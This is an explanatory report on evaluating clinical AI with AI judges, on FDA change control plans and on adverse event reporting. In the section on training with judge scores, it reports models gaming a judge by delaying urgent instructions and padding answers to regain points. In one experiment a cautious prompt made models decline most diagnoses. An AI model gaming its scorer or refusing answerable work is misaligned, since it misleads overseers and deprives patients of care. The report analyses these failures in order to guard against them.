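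Judges can share errors because their training is similar, but also because they use the same reference answers, which may contain a mistake. If the clinicians who wrote the criteria forgot about follow-up instructions, every judge that uses those criteria may overlook them. In the pediatric study, judges agreed with one another more than with physicians, and panels of different models matched the physicians no better than the best single judge did. In *LLM judges align with clinicians on clinical summaries*, Croxford and colleagues also found that having several judges work together on AI-written summaries added complexity but did not improve on the best one. In the scribe audit, adding a second model and a tiebreaker raised the share of confirmed errors by only one percentage point, while changing the instruction raised it by 70.

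Careful design removes some of the bias. *Large Language Model Dietary Recommendations for Multimorbidity with Conflicting Guidelines* describes a panel in which no judge graded a model from its own developer, because judges may favour their own family's answers. If the panel had no clear majority on a critical point, another model decided it, which happened for 24 percent of the answers. But an error that most of the judges missed would not have reached that model. Judges that discuss a case may also persuade one another of a wrong answer.

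A clinician who reviews only the cases where judges disagree will miss these shared errors too, so Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians also review a random sample of the cases where the judges agree.

### When training on a judge's scores makes care worse

Missed errors do more damage when a developer uses the judge's scores to improve the tool. In one common method, the tool writes several answers to the same question and the judge scores them. Training then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the judge overlooks a certain kind of error, this process doesn't discourage it, and may reinforce it when an answer containing the error scores higher for other reasons.

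Suppose a judge awards points for accuracy, tone and brevity but doesn't check whether a note includes follow-up instructions. An AI scribe that leaves out the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns will write shorter notes and may score higher. After several rounds of training, more notes may lack the advice while the average score goes up.

Abou Mrad and colleagues describe two experiments where something like this happened. In one, judges that used the medical criteria preferred the trained model, but judges without those criteria rated its answers less factually correct. In the other, the score was the sum of points for separate items, so the model could delay an urgent instruction, such as calling emergency services, and regain the lost points by adding other advice. Its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's on physicians' criteria not used in training.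 Neither experiment measured harm to patients.

The same thing can happen without training, if a developer tries many prompts and keeps the one with the best score. In Afrasyab's experiment, the main judge rated 81 percent of Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers unsafe without the cautious prompt and 51 percent with it. A developer who looked only at this score would have adopted the prompt. But among cases with enough information for a diagnosis, the share the model diagnosed correctly fell from 75 to 17 percent, because it declined to answer most of them. Across all four models, the share fell from 80.3 to 50.3 percent, although GPT-5.5 lost only two percentage points. Another AI judge graded these diagnoses and clinicians have not confirmed its grades, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

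Testing on too few cases can also show an improvement that does not recur in new cases. When Fox and colleagues had software rewrite the prompt for their fact-by-fact check, the chosen version did 5.2 percentage points better than the original on the 20 consultations used to select it. On 47 new consultations it did 2.3 points worse, though that difference could be due to chance.

Several clinical models trained on judges' scores have improved on benchmarks, and two of the reports included blinded ratings by clinicians. Abou Mrad and colleagues don't object to such training, but they argue that the judge that guided a change shouldn't provide the only evidence that the change worked. The same would apply when a maker uses a judge to pick an update. In their proposed test, the maker sets the criteria for success in advance. Assessors who had no part in choosing the new version then compare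 it with the old one on sealed cases, without knowing which is which. If the maker uses the results to revise the tool, it needs fresh cases for the next test. For high-risk uses, Abou Mrad and colleagues would keep a judge-trained tool investigational until a study in clinical practice supported it.

### What judges can still do well

Human reviewers also disagree with one another, so it would be unfair to compare AI judges with a perfect one. Three academic urologists reviewed an AI auditor's warnings about 124 consultations, using the same guidelines and transcripts, and their agreement about which warnings mattered was only slight to fair. In another study, cited in the scribe audit, ten clinicians assessed whether errors flagged in notes were genuine, and their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. When clinicians disagree this much,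 a judge's measured accuracy depends partly on which clinicians provide the reference.

Physicians also miss many errors. In an experiment with AI-drafted messages to patients, they caught about a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted. The best omission detector in the study by Fox and colleagues caught 37 percent of omissions, though on a different task. But the physicians caught omissions about as often as false statements, so they would complement a judge that is mainly good at catching false statements.

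A check can also help a hospital decide which cases its clinicians should review. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, tested this with a small model that a hospital can run on its own computers. The model worked through 551 acute-care cases, asking about symptoms and ordering tests in a simulated consultation. When it was ready to give a diagnosis, the system hid the diagnosis and the reasoning behind it, then had the same model rate, on five levels, whether the evidence was sufficient. The rating serves as a confidence score, so the check is closer to a confidence threshold than to a judge with detailed clinical criteria.

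The model made 88 wrong diagnoses. When the system accepted the highest-scoring half of the cases and sent the rest to clinicians, the clinicians received 85 of the 88 errors, a sensitivity of 96.6 percent. The other three errors were among the roughly 276 accepted cases, a passed-error rate of 1.1 percent. If clinicians had reviewed a random half instead, they would have seen about 44 of the errors.

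That success depended on the type of case. The system had to show on a sample of local cases that at least 95 percent of the diagnoses it accepted were correct, with a margin for chance. For a group with acute abdominal pain, it met this standard only by running each consultation five times and comparing the answers. For a mixture of specialties, and for liver cancer records without imaging results, it failed the standard and sent every case to a clinician. Qiu and colleagues consider this a proper outcome of the test, and sending every case to a clinician after a failed test is a sensible rule for hospitals too. When key evidence is missing, comparing five answers may not reveal an error, because the model may give the same wrong answer each time.

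### What a judge's report must contain

Many studies provide too little information to show how far the judge can be trusted. In a review of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges, 13 had no validation by human experts, and the others used a median of three experts. FDA guidance sets no validation thresholds for AI judges, although the agency's 2026 discussion paper extends the principle of independent adjudication to AI.

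Abou Mrad and colleagues propose a list of what a report should contain. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether the full list is practical, and one of them co-founded a company that works on autonomous clinical AI. Most of the items would have exposed a problem described above:

- The report gives the exact version of the model, the full prompts and criteria, the example answers, the settings and tools, and the rule for combining scores. The developer fixes all of these before the test. If a supplier updates the underlying model, the result is a new judge, even under the same product name. The report also lists any criteria that the developer considered and dropped.
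- It states the task, the patients, the language and the care setting. For an agent, it says how much of the earlier encounter the judge saw and whether it reviewed the agent's actions.
- Several clinicians apply the same criteria to the same cases, without seeing the judge's scores or one another's. The report keeps their original ratings and shows results separately for cases on which they agreed and cases on which they split.
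- For each yes-or-no criterion, the report gives the number of errors caught and missed, the false alarms and the correct passes. It adds sensitivity, specificity and a measure of agreement, with confidence intervals, and compares the results with thresholds that the developer set in advance.
- Results from a random sample appear separately from results on cases chosen for their high risk. Clinicians also review a random sample of the outputs that the judge did not flag, without knowing its verdict. In a mammography study, wrong suggestions from an AI roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.
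- For a panel, the report names each model and its family, and states how often the judges disagree and how often they make the same error, measured against clinicians' own labels.
- If the judge's scores train or monitor a tool, the report identifies who or what produced each label. It also gives the size and frequency of the clinicians' audits and the results that would trigger an investigation.

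## Predetermined change control plans: updates chosen by the tool's own tests

A maker that uses an AI judge to pick a better version of its device must then determine whether it may sell that version. Normally, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new FDA submission. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) removes this requirement for changes the maker can list in advance. The FDA reviews the list and the planned tests when it authorizes the device. The maker can later implement the changes, run the tests and release the new version without another submission. Patients may get improvements months sooner, but the maker decides whether its own update has passed, and it can mistake a high score that occurred by chance for an improvement.

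### The law and the guidance

Congress authorized these plans in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the US device statute. Under the text in govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*, a device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a maker can't get authorization for a weak product by promising to fix it later. A device cleared through 510(k) must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may set performance requirements for the changes and require notification if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

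A device with a change control plan can serve as the predicate for another company's product, but that company must compare its product with the version of the device that existed before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, updates the FDA had never examined could become the standard for the next product.

Section 515C doesn't mention De Novo requests, the route Atman hopes to take with its heart-failure agent, but the FDA accepts change control plans in those requests too. It expects to write special controls for such devices, and these may include requirements for the plan itself.

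The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan should contain. The agency issued the current edition in August 2025. In both editions, a plan describes the planned changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely effects. The detailed recommendations below come from the 2024 edition. They aren't binding, but makers must follow a plan once the FDA has authorized it. If a maker departs from its plan, the FDA would generally consider the device adulterated and misbranded, and could respond with a seizure or an injunction.

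### From a listed change to a released update

The first part of a plan, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends keeping the list to a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. A maker might retrain a model on more data, accept images from another camera, or improve results in a subgroup of patients the device already covers. The maker should also state how often it expects to update the device and whether every hospital will get the same version.

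Changes made under a plan must stay within the device's intended use and, in general, its indications for use. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software helps primary-care doctors assess skin lesions, and its plan lets the maker extend it to new smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification. But a version that advised patients directly would need a new submission, because it would bring risks the plan hadn't addressed. So a maker probably couldn't use a plan to turn an assistant into an autonomous tool.

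The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the maker will produce and test each change. In another FDA example, software sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable, and the maker wants to reduce false alarms. Its protocol would cover four steps:

1. **Data management.** The maker states which patients and hospitals will supply new data, how it will establish the right answers, and how it will keep test data apart from training data.
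2. **Retraining.** It identifies the parts of the model that may change and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a shift in the kind of data arriving.
3. **Performance evaluation.** It fixes the study design, the measures, the statistical tests and the results a new version must reach. In this example, false alarms must fall significantly, while sensitivity stays within a preset margin of the original device's.
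4. **Update procedures.** It explains how it will install the new version, tell users about it and watch for problems afterwards.

Comparing each update with the original device guards against small losses adding up. If the plan instead let each version lose up to two percentage points of sensitivity compared with the one before, five updates that each lost 1.5 points would all pass, and sensitivity would fall from, say, 95 to 87.5 percent. The FDA asks makers to compare each new version with both the original and the latest one.

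The last part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. For the heart-failure agent, one update might let it read laboratory results from a second hospital, and another might let it raise doses without a clinician in more cases. Even if each update passed its own test, the two together could leave the agent raising doses without a clinician based on potassium values that it reads less reliably.

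### Who decides what counts as correct

To test an update, a maker needs a reference standard, the best available way to establish each patient's true condition. The FDA asks makers to justify their choice of standard. If clinicians provide it, the maker should state in the plan how many there are, what qualifies them, what information they see and how they settle disagreements.

The FDA also asks whether any part of the reference standard is automated. So the 2024 edition doesn't rule out an AI judge, and the 2025 edition sets no accuracy threshold for one, according to Abou Mrad and colleagues. The most useful question for such a judge is a later, statistical one: are the reference standard's errors independent of the device's errors, or do they tend to occur in the same cases? If a judge and a scribe both overlook missing follow-up instructions, the scribe's notes will look better than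 they are. A maker has to answer this question in its plan, but the guidance doesn't specify which answers are acceptable.

A maker can't change the reference standard midway. In one example, a maker of ventilator software needs a new submission because it has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, even though its plan listed the retraining. By the same reasoning, a maker whose plan calls for three cardiologists couldn't replace them with an AI judge if they became too slow or expensive.

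The guidance is stricter about test data. These should be independent of the training and tuning data, and should generally come from several sites that supplied no training data, which comes close to external validation. The maker must also sequester the test data, keeping them from the tool's developers. But it can hold the data itself, whereas an outside contractor held IDx's test data.

### Failed tests, automatic updates and notice to users

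A plan should state that if a new version misses its acceptance criteria and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker will record the failure and not release the change. However, the maker may test again if an investigation finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. This is sensible when, for example, a hospital sent corrupted files. But a maker disappointed by a result has a reason to look for such a cause, and each new test gives a useless update another chance to pass. An update with a 5 percent chance of passing one test has an almost 10 percent chance of passing at least one of two.

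The FDA doesn't see the test result before patients get the new version. The maker generates the evidence it would otherwise have submitted and keeps it in its own quality records. The maker summarizes its changes when it next files a submission for the device, but the FDA doesn't intend to reassess whether they were adequate. The FDA's main opportunity to insist on a good test is therefore before it authorizes the plan. If the FDA and the maker can't agree on a test, the FDA may authorize the device without a plan.

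The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, in which software puts a change into effect without a decision by the maker's staff. It recognizes that these are more complex, suggests that makers limit what an update may alter, and recommends discussing the details with the agency first. The tool's own test may be the only check that prevents a bad version from reaching patients.

The labeling should state that the device has a plan and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. The FDA recommends that, after an update, the labeling describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. It also asks makers whether users can read the new labeling before they install an update, whether users can decline the update, and whether the maker can return devices to an earlier version. The answers matter to hospitals because one that has set its own alert threshold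 for the old version may get far more or far fewer alerts from the new one.

### What is public about authorized plans

The examples above are hypothetical, and the FDA says that none describes an authorized device. In August 2026, Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026) reported a real case, the clearance of a GE HealthCare program for planning cancer treatment. A hospital can't tell from the word "self-updating" alone who checks the next version, because a plan can cover either a program that retrains itself in the hospital or updates that a company's engineers prepare, test and install.

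Hospitals can look for a tool's change plan in the summary that accompanies its FDA authorization. The FDA recommends that the summary list the planned changes, the test methods, the performance each change must reach and how users will be told about it. Makers may leave out trade secrets, but a hospital should at least be able to find out whether a new version must outperform the old one or only match it, and whose patients it will be tested on. If the summary doesn't say who sets the reference standard, the hospital can ask for that part of the protocol before it buys the tool.

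It is also hard to say how common PCCPs are. The Congressional Research Service counts authorized AI devices but not those with a plan. Interest is growing outside the United States, though. Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025) describes the "burgeoning global adoption" of PCCPs. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalized a document on how agencies may adopt them.

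### Twenty versions and no improvement

Suppose an AI scribe writes 90 percent of its notes without an important error. Its maker tries 20 new prompts, none of which changes that true rate. The maker tests each prompt on 900 notes and keeps the one with the highest score.

With 900 notes, each measured score has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 900) = 0.01, or one percentage point. About two-thirds of the scores will fall between 89 and 91 percent, and a few will fall further out. The maker keeps only the highest, so it keeps the prompt with the most luck. On average, the largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies 1.87 standard deviations above the mean:

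expected maximum = ∫ *x* · 20 · φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*)¹⁹ d*x* ≈ 1.87

Here φ is the normal density and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a single draw falls below *x*. The winning prompt will therefore score about 91.9 percent on average. The maker sees an improvement of 1.9 points, even though the scribe performs the same for patients as before.

This assumes that the 20 errors are independent, as they would be if each prompt were tested on its own 900 notes. If all the prompts are tested on the same notes, some of the error affects every score equally and doesn't change which prompt scores highest. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the apparent gain shrinks to 1.3 points.

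When the versions really differ, choosing the top scorer can still help the maker find a good candidate, but the test exaggerates how good that candidate is. If the versions' true scores also varied with a standard deviation of one point, the winner would score about 2.6 points above the average version, and half of that gain would be real.

### How a sealed test set helps, and how it wears out

The remedy is to test the winning prompt again on notes that weren't used to choose it. Suppose an outside laboratory holds 900 such notes and receives only the winning prompt. The prompt's luck on the first set doesn't carry over, so its score on the laboratory's notes will average 90 percent, and the apparent improvement disappears.

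A plan might accept an update only if its score is significantly above 90 percent at the usual 5 percent level, which here means at least 91.6 percent. A prompt whose true score is only 90 percent then has a 5 percent chance of passing the sealed test. The maker tried 20 prompts on its first set, so the chance that at least one would pass there was 64 percent, even if none was truly better than 90 percent.

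| Equally good versions tried on one set | Average apparent gain of the best | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 5% |
| 5 | 1.2 points | 23% |
| 10 | 1.5 points | 40% |
| 20 | 1.9 points | 64% |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 99% |

The same table shows how a sealed set becomes less reliable with repeated use. If the winner fails, the maker may send the laboratory its second choice, then its third. By the twentieth attempt, the chance that a useless prompt has passed is 64 percent again, and the sealed set has become another selection test. This can happen even if the laboratory never reveals any notes, because the maker learns something from each pass or fail. A tool that retrained itself every night and was tested on the same set each time would use it 365 times a year.

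The FDA asks makers who plan to reuse test data how they will keep developers from learning too much about the data and the results, but it doesn't limit the number of uses. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that rotating the test cases isn't enough by itself. They want release decisions to depend on cases that weren't used to select the update, or on a preset protocol that limits what developers learn from repeated tests. One simple protocol would allow five attempts and test each at the 1 percent significance level, which keeps the overall chance of accepting a useless update just under 5 percent. This would raise the passing score from about 91.6 percent to about 92.3 percent.

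The main reason to reuse a test set is the work of labeling a new one. A prompt that really was one point better would pass the 900-note test at the 5 percent level only about a quarter of the time. The laboratory would need about 5,600 notes to raise that chance to 80 percent. At ten minutes per note, labeling alone would take one clinician almost half a working year, and the maker would need a new set for later updates.

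Makers could share some of this cost. Sandalow and colleagues report that in November 2024 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee recommended official reference datasets that any company could use to test its product. Its members also discussed whether independent bodies should do the testing. The two ideas would work best together. If companies could download a reference dataset, they would soon tune their products to it. An independent laboratory could keep the cases private, count each company's attempts and replace the dataset after too many attempts.

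### Independent evaluation of judge-selected updates

Testing on new cases corrects for versions that scored well by chance, but not for errors the test consistently misses. In the earlier example, the maker shipped the worse version, B, because its automated test missed most of B's errors. B would score better again if the maker ran the same test on a sealed set of similar cases, and a larger set would make the maker more confident in the wrong choice.

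Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore propose an extra condition for updates that an AI judge has selected. The maker would have to document an independent clinical evaluation of the change as part of the plan's modification protocol, but would still not need a new FDA submission. The evidence required would depend on the risk. For a narrow change that could do little harm, a blinded comparison on stored cases might be enough, followed by a gradual, monitored release. A broad change that was hard to reverse would need a study in the clinics that use the tool. The maker would also decide beforehand which clinical results would make it return to the old version, even if the judge's scores had gone up.

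The condition would catch the problem with version B if the clinicians looked for the errors the judge missed. It wouldn't by itself let the FDA stop a bad update, because the evaluation would stay in the maker's records like the other test results. For an autonomous tool, the FDA could ask to receive the evaluation before the maker releases the update.

Device companies have pushed in the other direction. In April 2025 their trade association, AdvaMed, criticized the FDA's 2024 guidance as "inconsistent with the statutory authority" for PCCPs (McCarty, 2025, *Advamed AI policy document criticizes FDA's AI PCCP guidance*). Jessica Paulsen said in an FDA webinar that some public comments had asked the agency to allow more types of change. The statute partly supports AdvaMed's complaint. Section 515C doesn't limit the number of changes in a plan or mention indications for use, while the FDA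 recommends a limited number and generally expects them to stay within the indications. But Congress wrote that the FDA "may" approve a plan, which leaves the agency room to be selective.

Companies can also argue that delay harms patients. A maker that knows why its tool misreads potassium values should be able to correct it quickly, and independently evaluating every update could use up the time that a plan saves. This is a good argument for exempting simple corrections that the maker can verify against a fixed rule. It is a much weaker argument for exempting a new version supported only by a higher score from an AI judge, because nobody yet knows whether that version helps patients.

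The FDA could both let plans cover more kinds of change and ask for better evidence about each one. It wouldn't need a new law, because section 515C already allows performance requirements for changes under a plan. For a new type of device such as the heart-failure agent, the agency could include the independent evaluation in the special controls, which later devices of the same type would also have to meet.

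### When a supplier changes the underlying model

A tool built on another company's language model can change even if its maker does nothing, because the supplier may update the model under the same name or withdraw it. The FDA's guidance mentions new operating systems and cloud infrastructure as changes that a plan might cover. A new language model is a far bigger change, because it may give a different answer to the same clinical question. The 2024 edition makes no exception for changes that come from a supplier. A maker that let the new model into its device would probably need a new submission, unless its plan covered the switch and the new version had passed the planned tests.

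Writing such a plan is difficult. The FDA wants to know which parts of the model will change, how, and with what data. A maker can't answer these questions about a model that its supplier hasn't built yet, and may not be able to answer them about one already on sale. Sandalow and colleagues report that the FDA's advisers foresaw this problem because companies such as OpenAI don't disclose their training data.

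The maker has more control over when it switches to a new model. Its contract could require the supplier to keep a fixed version available and give long notice before withdrawing it. The maker could then run the new model in shadow deployment beside the old one and switch only after the full set of planned tests. Without enough notice, the maker may have to choose between using an untested model and turning the tool off.

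The problem is worse if the same supplier's model also powers the AI judge. Suppose 10 percent of a scribe's notes contain an error and the judge catches 60 percent of them, so it flags 6 percent of all notes (ignoring false alarms). After an update, the judge catches 45 percent of the errors and flags 4.5 percent of notes. The scribe's error rate seems to have fallen by a quarter, although it is still 10 percent.

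To detect this, Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend having the judge regrade a fixed set of clinician-labeled cases. If the judge now misses errors that it used to catch, it has changed. But a fixed set can't show how the judge performs on today's patients, so clinicians also need to keep reviewing fresh cases. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest using a cumulative-sum chart to track how often the clinicians disagree with the judge. The chart adds up small departures from the expected rate, so a slow decline in the judge's performance eventually pushes the total past a warning line, even if no single week looks alarming.

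If the judge proves unreliable, the maker can't always switch it off, because a judge that blocks unsafe outputs is a safeguard. The maker should have tested a replacement before release. For the heart-failure agent, the obvious replacement is to send every proposed dose change to a clinician, which works only if the clinic still has enough staff to review them.

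## Adverse event reports: self-testing defibrillators and AI software

Once a device is on sale, the FDA learns about its failures largely through reports from manufacturers and hospitals, which it publishes in the MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database. Partly because of these reports, the FDA tightened the rules for automated external defibrillators, which automatically determine whether a patient needs a shock and test their own hardware every day. Reports about AI software have been much less useful, mainly because a wrong result often looks like a right one, so nobody notices the failure.

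### Who has to report, and when

Part 803 of the federal device regulations requires reports from manufacturers, importers and "user facilities", such as hospitals and nursing homes. A doctor's office isn't a user facility, so a primary-care practice has no duty to report, even if it uses an autonomous tool every day. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
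|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again | FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection |
| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and manufacturer | 30 days |
| Importer | Malfunctions | Manufacturer | 30 days |
| User facility | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| User facility | Serious injuries | Manufacturer | 10 working days |

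The manufacturer's reporting deadline runs from the day it learns of the event. An injury is serious if it threatens the patient's life, causes permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. A manufacturer can't dismiss an event just because nothing broke. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the cause can also be poor design, poor labeling or a user's mistake.

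An adverse event report names the product and its manufacturer, gives the date, and classifies the event as a death, an injury or a malfunction. The reporter picks codes for the device's problem and its effect on the patient, and describes the event in free text. The manufacturer can add its own evaluation. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* also lists fields for the lot number, the expiry date and whether the device was returned to the manufacturer for examination. These fields suit physical devices such as infusion pumps better than software. No field records whether the device had a self-check or the result of that check.

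The FDA said in a March 2026 press release that it would replace MAUDE in May with a newer platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which already displays reports on drugs and vaccines. But The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) still used the old database in mid-July, and the agency's list of device news, FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), mentions updated report codes in August but, as of late November, no switch. The new platform is meant to publish reports as they arrive, which would let researchers see them sooner, but the announcement didn't change who must report or what they must include.

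### Why a count is not a rate

The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*. The agency warns against using them to calculate how often a device fails or to compare devices. One reason is that MAUDE, its database of these reports, doesn't record how often a device is used. Suppose clinics use one eye-screening tool a million times and send in 20 reports, and use a second tool 50,000 times and send in five. The first tool has four times as many reports, but the second has five times as many per use (10 per 100,000 uses against two).

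That comparison also assumes that clinics report the same share of failures for both tools. Babic and colleagues point out that a company may have many reports because it is more conscientious about filing them than other companies are. David Kenner of the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists describes a new study of device makers' reports in general, not only those about AI (*Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, 2026). The researchers found that the FDA had let some companies submit "incomplete, inaccurate, and delayed" information, which left at least 12,000 adverse events uncounted.

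An event in MAUDE may also have nothing to do with the device. A reporter doesn't have to prove that the device caused the harm, and the FDA doesn't verify this before publishing the report. Reports can therefore alert the agency to a problem, but someone then has to investigate it by other means.

### Defibrillators that test themselves

When a person's heart stops pumping because its electrical rhythm has become chaotic, a shock within minutes can restore a normal rhythm. An automated external defibrillator lets a bystander give that shock. The bystander sticks two pads to the person's chest, and the device reads the heart's electrical signal and determines whether a shock would help. If so, a fully automatic model delivers it, while a semi-automatic one tells the bystander to press a button. The bystander cannot check the result, so these devices were acting on patients without a clinician's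 review long before IDx-DR.

Most of the time, though, a defibrillator hangs unused on a wall. It typically tests its battery and circuits every day and shows the result with a status light. Without this self-check, nobody would notice a dead battery until someone needed the device. But as with any self-check, a green light shows only that the device passed its own test, and the device may still fail if that test is faulty.

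Defibtech, a Connecticut manufacturer, recalled defibrillators in 2007 after finding that its software could let a later self-test clear a low-battery warning that an earlier test had correctly raised. The device could then appear ready while its battery was too weak to deliver a shock. Because the first test had caught the fault, a count of detected faults would have overstated how well the self-tests worked.

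### What made the FDA demand more evidence

The first automated defibrillator reached the market through 510(k) in 1985. According to the Federal Register's *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval for Automated External Defibrillator System* (2013), the FDA treated it as a combination of two older devices, a simple defibrillator and a detector of abnormal heart rhythms. The detector was then in class III, so the new device was too. Class III devices normally need premarket approval, but the law let device types from before 1976, and later devices equivalent to them, stay on 510(k) until the FDA required that approval. The agency took 30 years to require it for automated defibrillators.

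From January 2005 to September 2014, the FDA received about 72,000 reports associated with defibrillator failures, according to Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology's *FDA Strengthens Review of Automated External Defibrillators* (2015). Manufacturers issued 111 recalls affecting more than two million devices. One recurring cause was weak control over parts bought from suppliers. The FDA has difficulty detecting this in a 510(k) submission because it doesn't generally inspect the factory before it clears a device.

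For the reasons above, the figure of 72,000 isn't a failure rate, and the FDA didn't use it as one. The agency read the reports together with the recalls, which identified specific design and manufacturing faults. In 2011, a panel of outside advisers looked at both and concluded that regulating defibrillators through 510(k) hadn't worked.

The final order, which the Federal Register (2015) published that February, requires premarket approval for defibrillators and for the accessories they need to work, such as pads and batteries. The main change was that the FDA would now examine how each company designed and built its devices, inspect its production and review later changes that could affect safety. The agency expected most manufacturers to have enough clinical data already, without running new trials.

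Manufacturers and others submitted 66 comments on the proposal. Many argued that defibrillators had already proved their worth and that a costlier review would slow innovation and reduce the number of devices installed. This was a serious objection because defibrillators can save lives only where they are available. The FDA accepted that manufacturers' costs might rise but expected better quality to make recalls less costly. Companies that announced by April 2015 that they would apply could keep selling their current models, and the agency didn't plan to enforce the requirement until July 2016, according to RAPS's *High Failure Rate for AEDs Prompts FDA Change*. The deadline for accessories was 2020, and the FDA revised that too (FDA's *Necessary Automated External Defibrillator Accessories* (2020)).

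Several commenters blamed the failures on owners who let batteries and pads expire. The FDA agreed that training and maintenance mattered, but said its review had focused on faults in design and manufacture. Other commenters proposed special controls, such as standard tests and monitoring after sale, which would have kept the devices in the 510(k) pathway. The FDA replied that it didn't have enough information to conclude that such controls would be adequate, given the design and manufacturing problems it had found.

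Defibtech received premarket approval for six models in February 2018, including the DDU-100, a version of the device first cleared through 510(k) in 2003, according to FDA's *Lifeline/ReviveR DDU-100, Lifeline/ReviveR AUTO DDU-120, Lifeline/ReviveR VIEW DDU-2300* (2018). However, RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes a JAMA study which found that more than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the last decade later had serious recalls. The recalled devices had no consistent features that a reviewer could have used to identify them beforehand.

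### What the reports on AI devices contain

Reports from actual use should matter even more for AI software, because makers usually test it less on patients beforehand. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial. But few AI devices have any adverse event reports, and many of those reports contain little information about the AI.

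In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports on devices that use AI and judged that the AI might have contributed to 108 of the events, or 25 percent. Another 148 reports, about a third, contained too little information to tell. Excluding those, the AI may have contributed to 38 percent of the events, but the true share across all 429 reports could be well above or below that, depending on what happened in the unclear cases.

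Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices cleared through 510(k) to 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood-sugar meter that works with a phone app, accounted for 594 of the reports (63 percent). They write that fewer than five devices produced over 98 percent of the reports, but in their table the four largest product types account for only 82 percent. Even by the lower figure, MAUDE contains almost nothing about most AI devices.

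Many of the 943 reports concern ordinary problems. One man got a wrong blood-sugar reading because he used expired test strips. Both reports classified as deaths came from the same meter, and neither the family nor the company linked the death to the device in either case. In another report, software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries cleared a patient who later developed serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. The company traced the mistake to one of its human analysts, not to the software.

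Two less dramatic reports may matter more. In both, a system that sends patients' heart-monitor alarms to staff failed to deliver emergency alerts to the right people. Nobody suffered serious harm, so the reports were classified as malfunctions. Ranking devices by number of reports would put this system near the bottom, although a missed alarm could easily kill a patient.

The reports often lacked important details. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, although 90 percent of reports on other devices also leave it out. The date was missing from 32 percent, compared with 22 percent for devices in general, and the reporter's occupation from 30 percent, compared with 13 percent. Without a date, an investigator may not be able to work out which version of the software was running.

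Later studies found the same scarcity. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 489 events involving only 36 devices (5.2 percent of its sample). Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 903 AI devices with MAUDE and with manufacturers' safety notices in 18 European countries. They found MAUDE reports for 52 devices and nothing in either source for 826.

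The recalls in the same study suggest that this is not simply because most AI devices work well. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices. The researchers found no MAUDE report for 29 of those 43. For 22, about half of the recalled devices, they found no public sign of trouble in either MAUDE or European notices. They searched by product and company name and may have missed some reports, but they would have to have missed many to change this pattern.

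Vague reports may deserve more attention than they get. Manufacturers recalled nine of the 18 devices that had an entry coded as "insufficient information", compared with 34 of the other 885. The study didn't separate reports filed before a recall from those filed after it, so some vague entries may be a result of the recall rather than an early warning.

### Following one wrong output

When a defibrillator fails to deliver a shock, the people around the patient usually see it, and an engineer can examine the device afterward. Evidence of a wrong decision by software can be lost at several points before it reaches the FDA. Suppose the heart-failure agent is on sale and makes the mistake described earlier, raising a patient's spironolactone dose because of an outdated potassium result, and its self-check passes the decision.

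The agent's log shows a completed check and a normal result. In many patients, the next blood test shows slightly high potassium and a nurse lowers the dose. Because no one was harmed, no one thinks to report the device, although the same mistake could stop another patient's heart.

This patient arrives at an emergency department with an abnormal heart rhythm. The doctors find high potassium and see spironolactone on the list of medicines. High potassium is a well-known side effect of the drug, so they treat it, stop the drug and record a drug reaction. They may not know that software chose the dose. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists failure to recognize the device's role among the main reasons device harms go unreported, along with not knowing how to report and a culture of not reporting.

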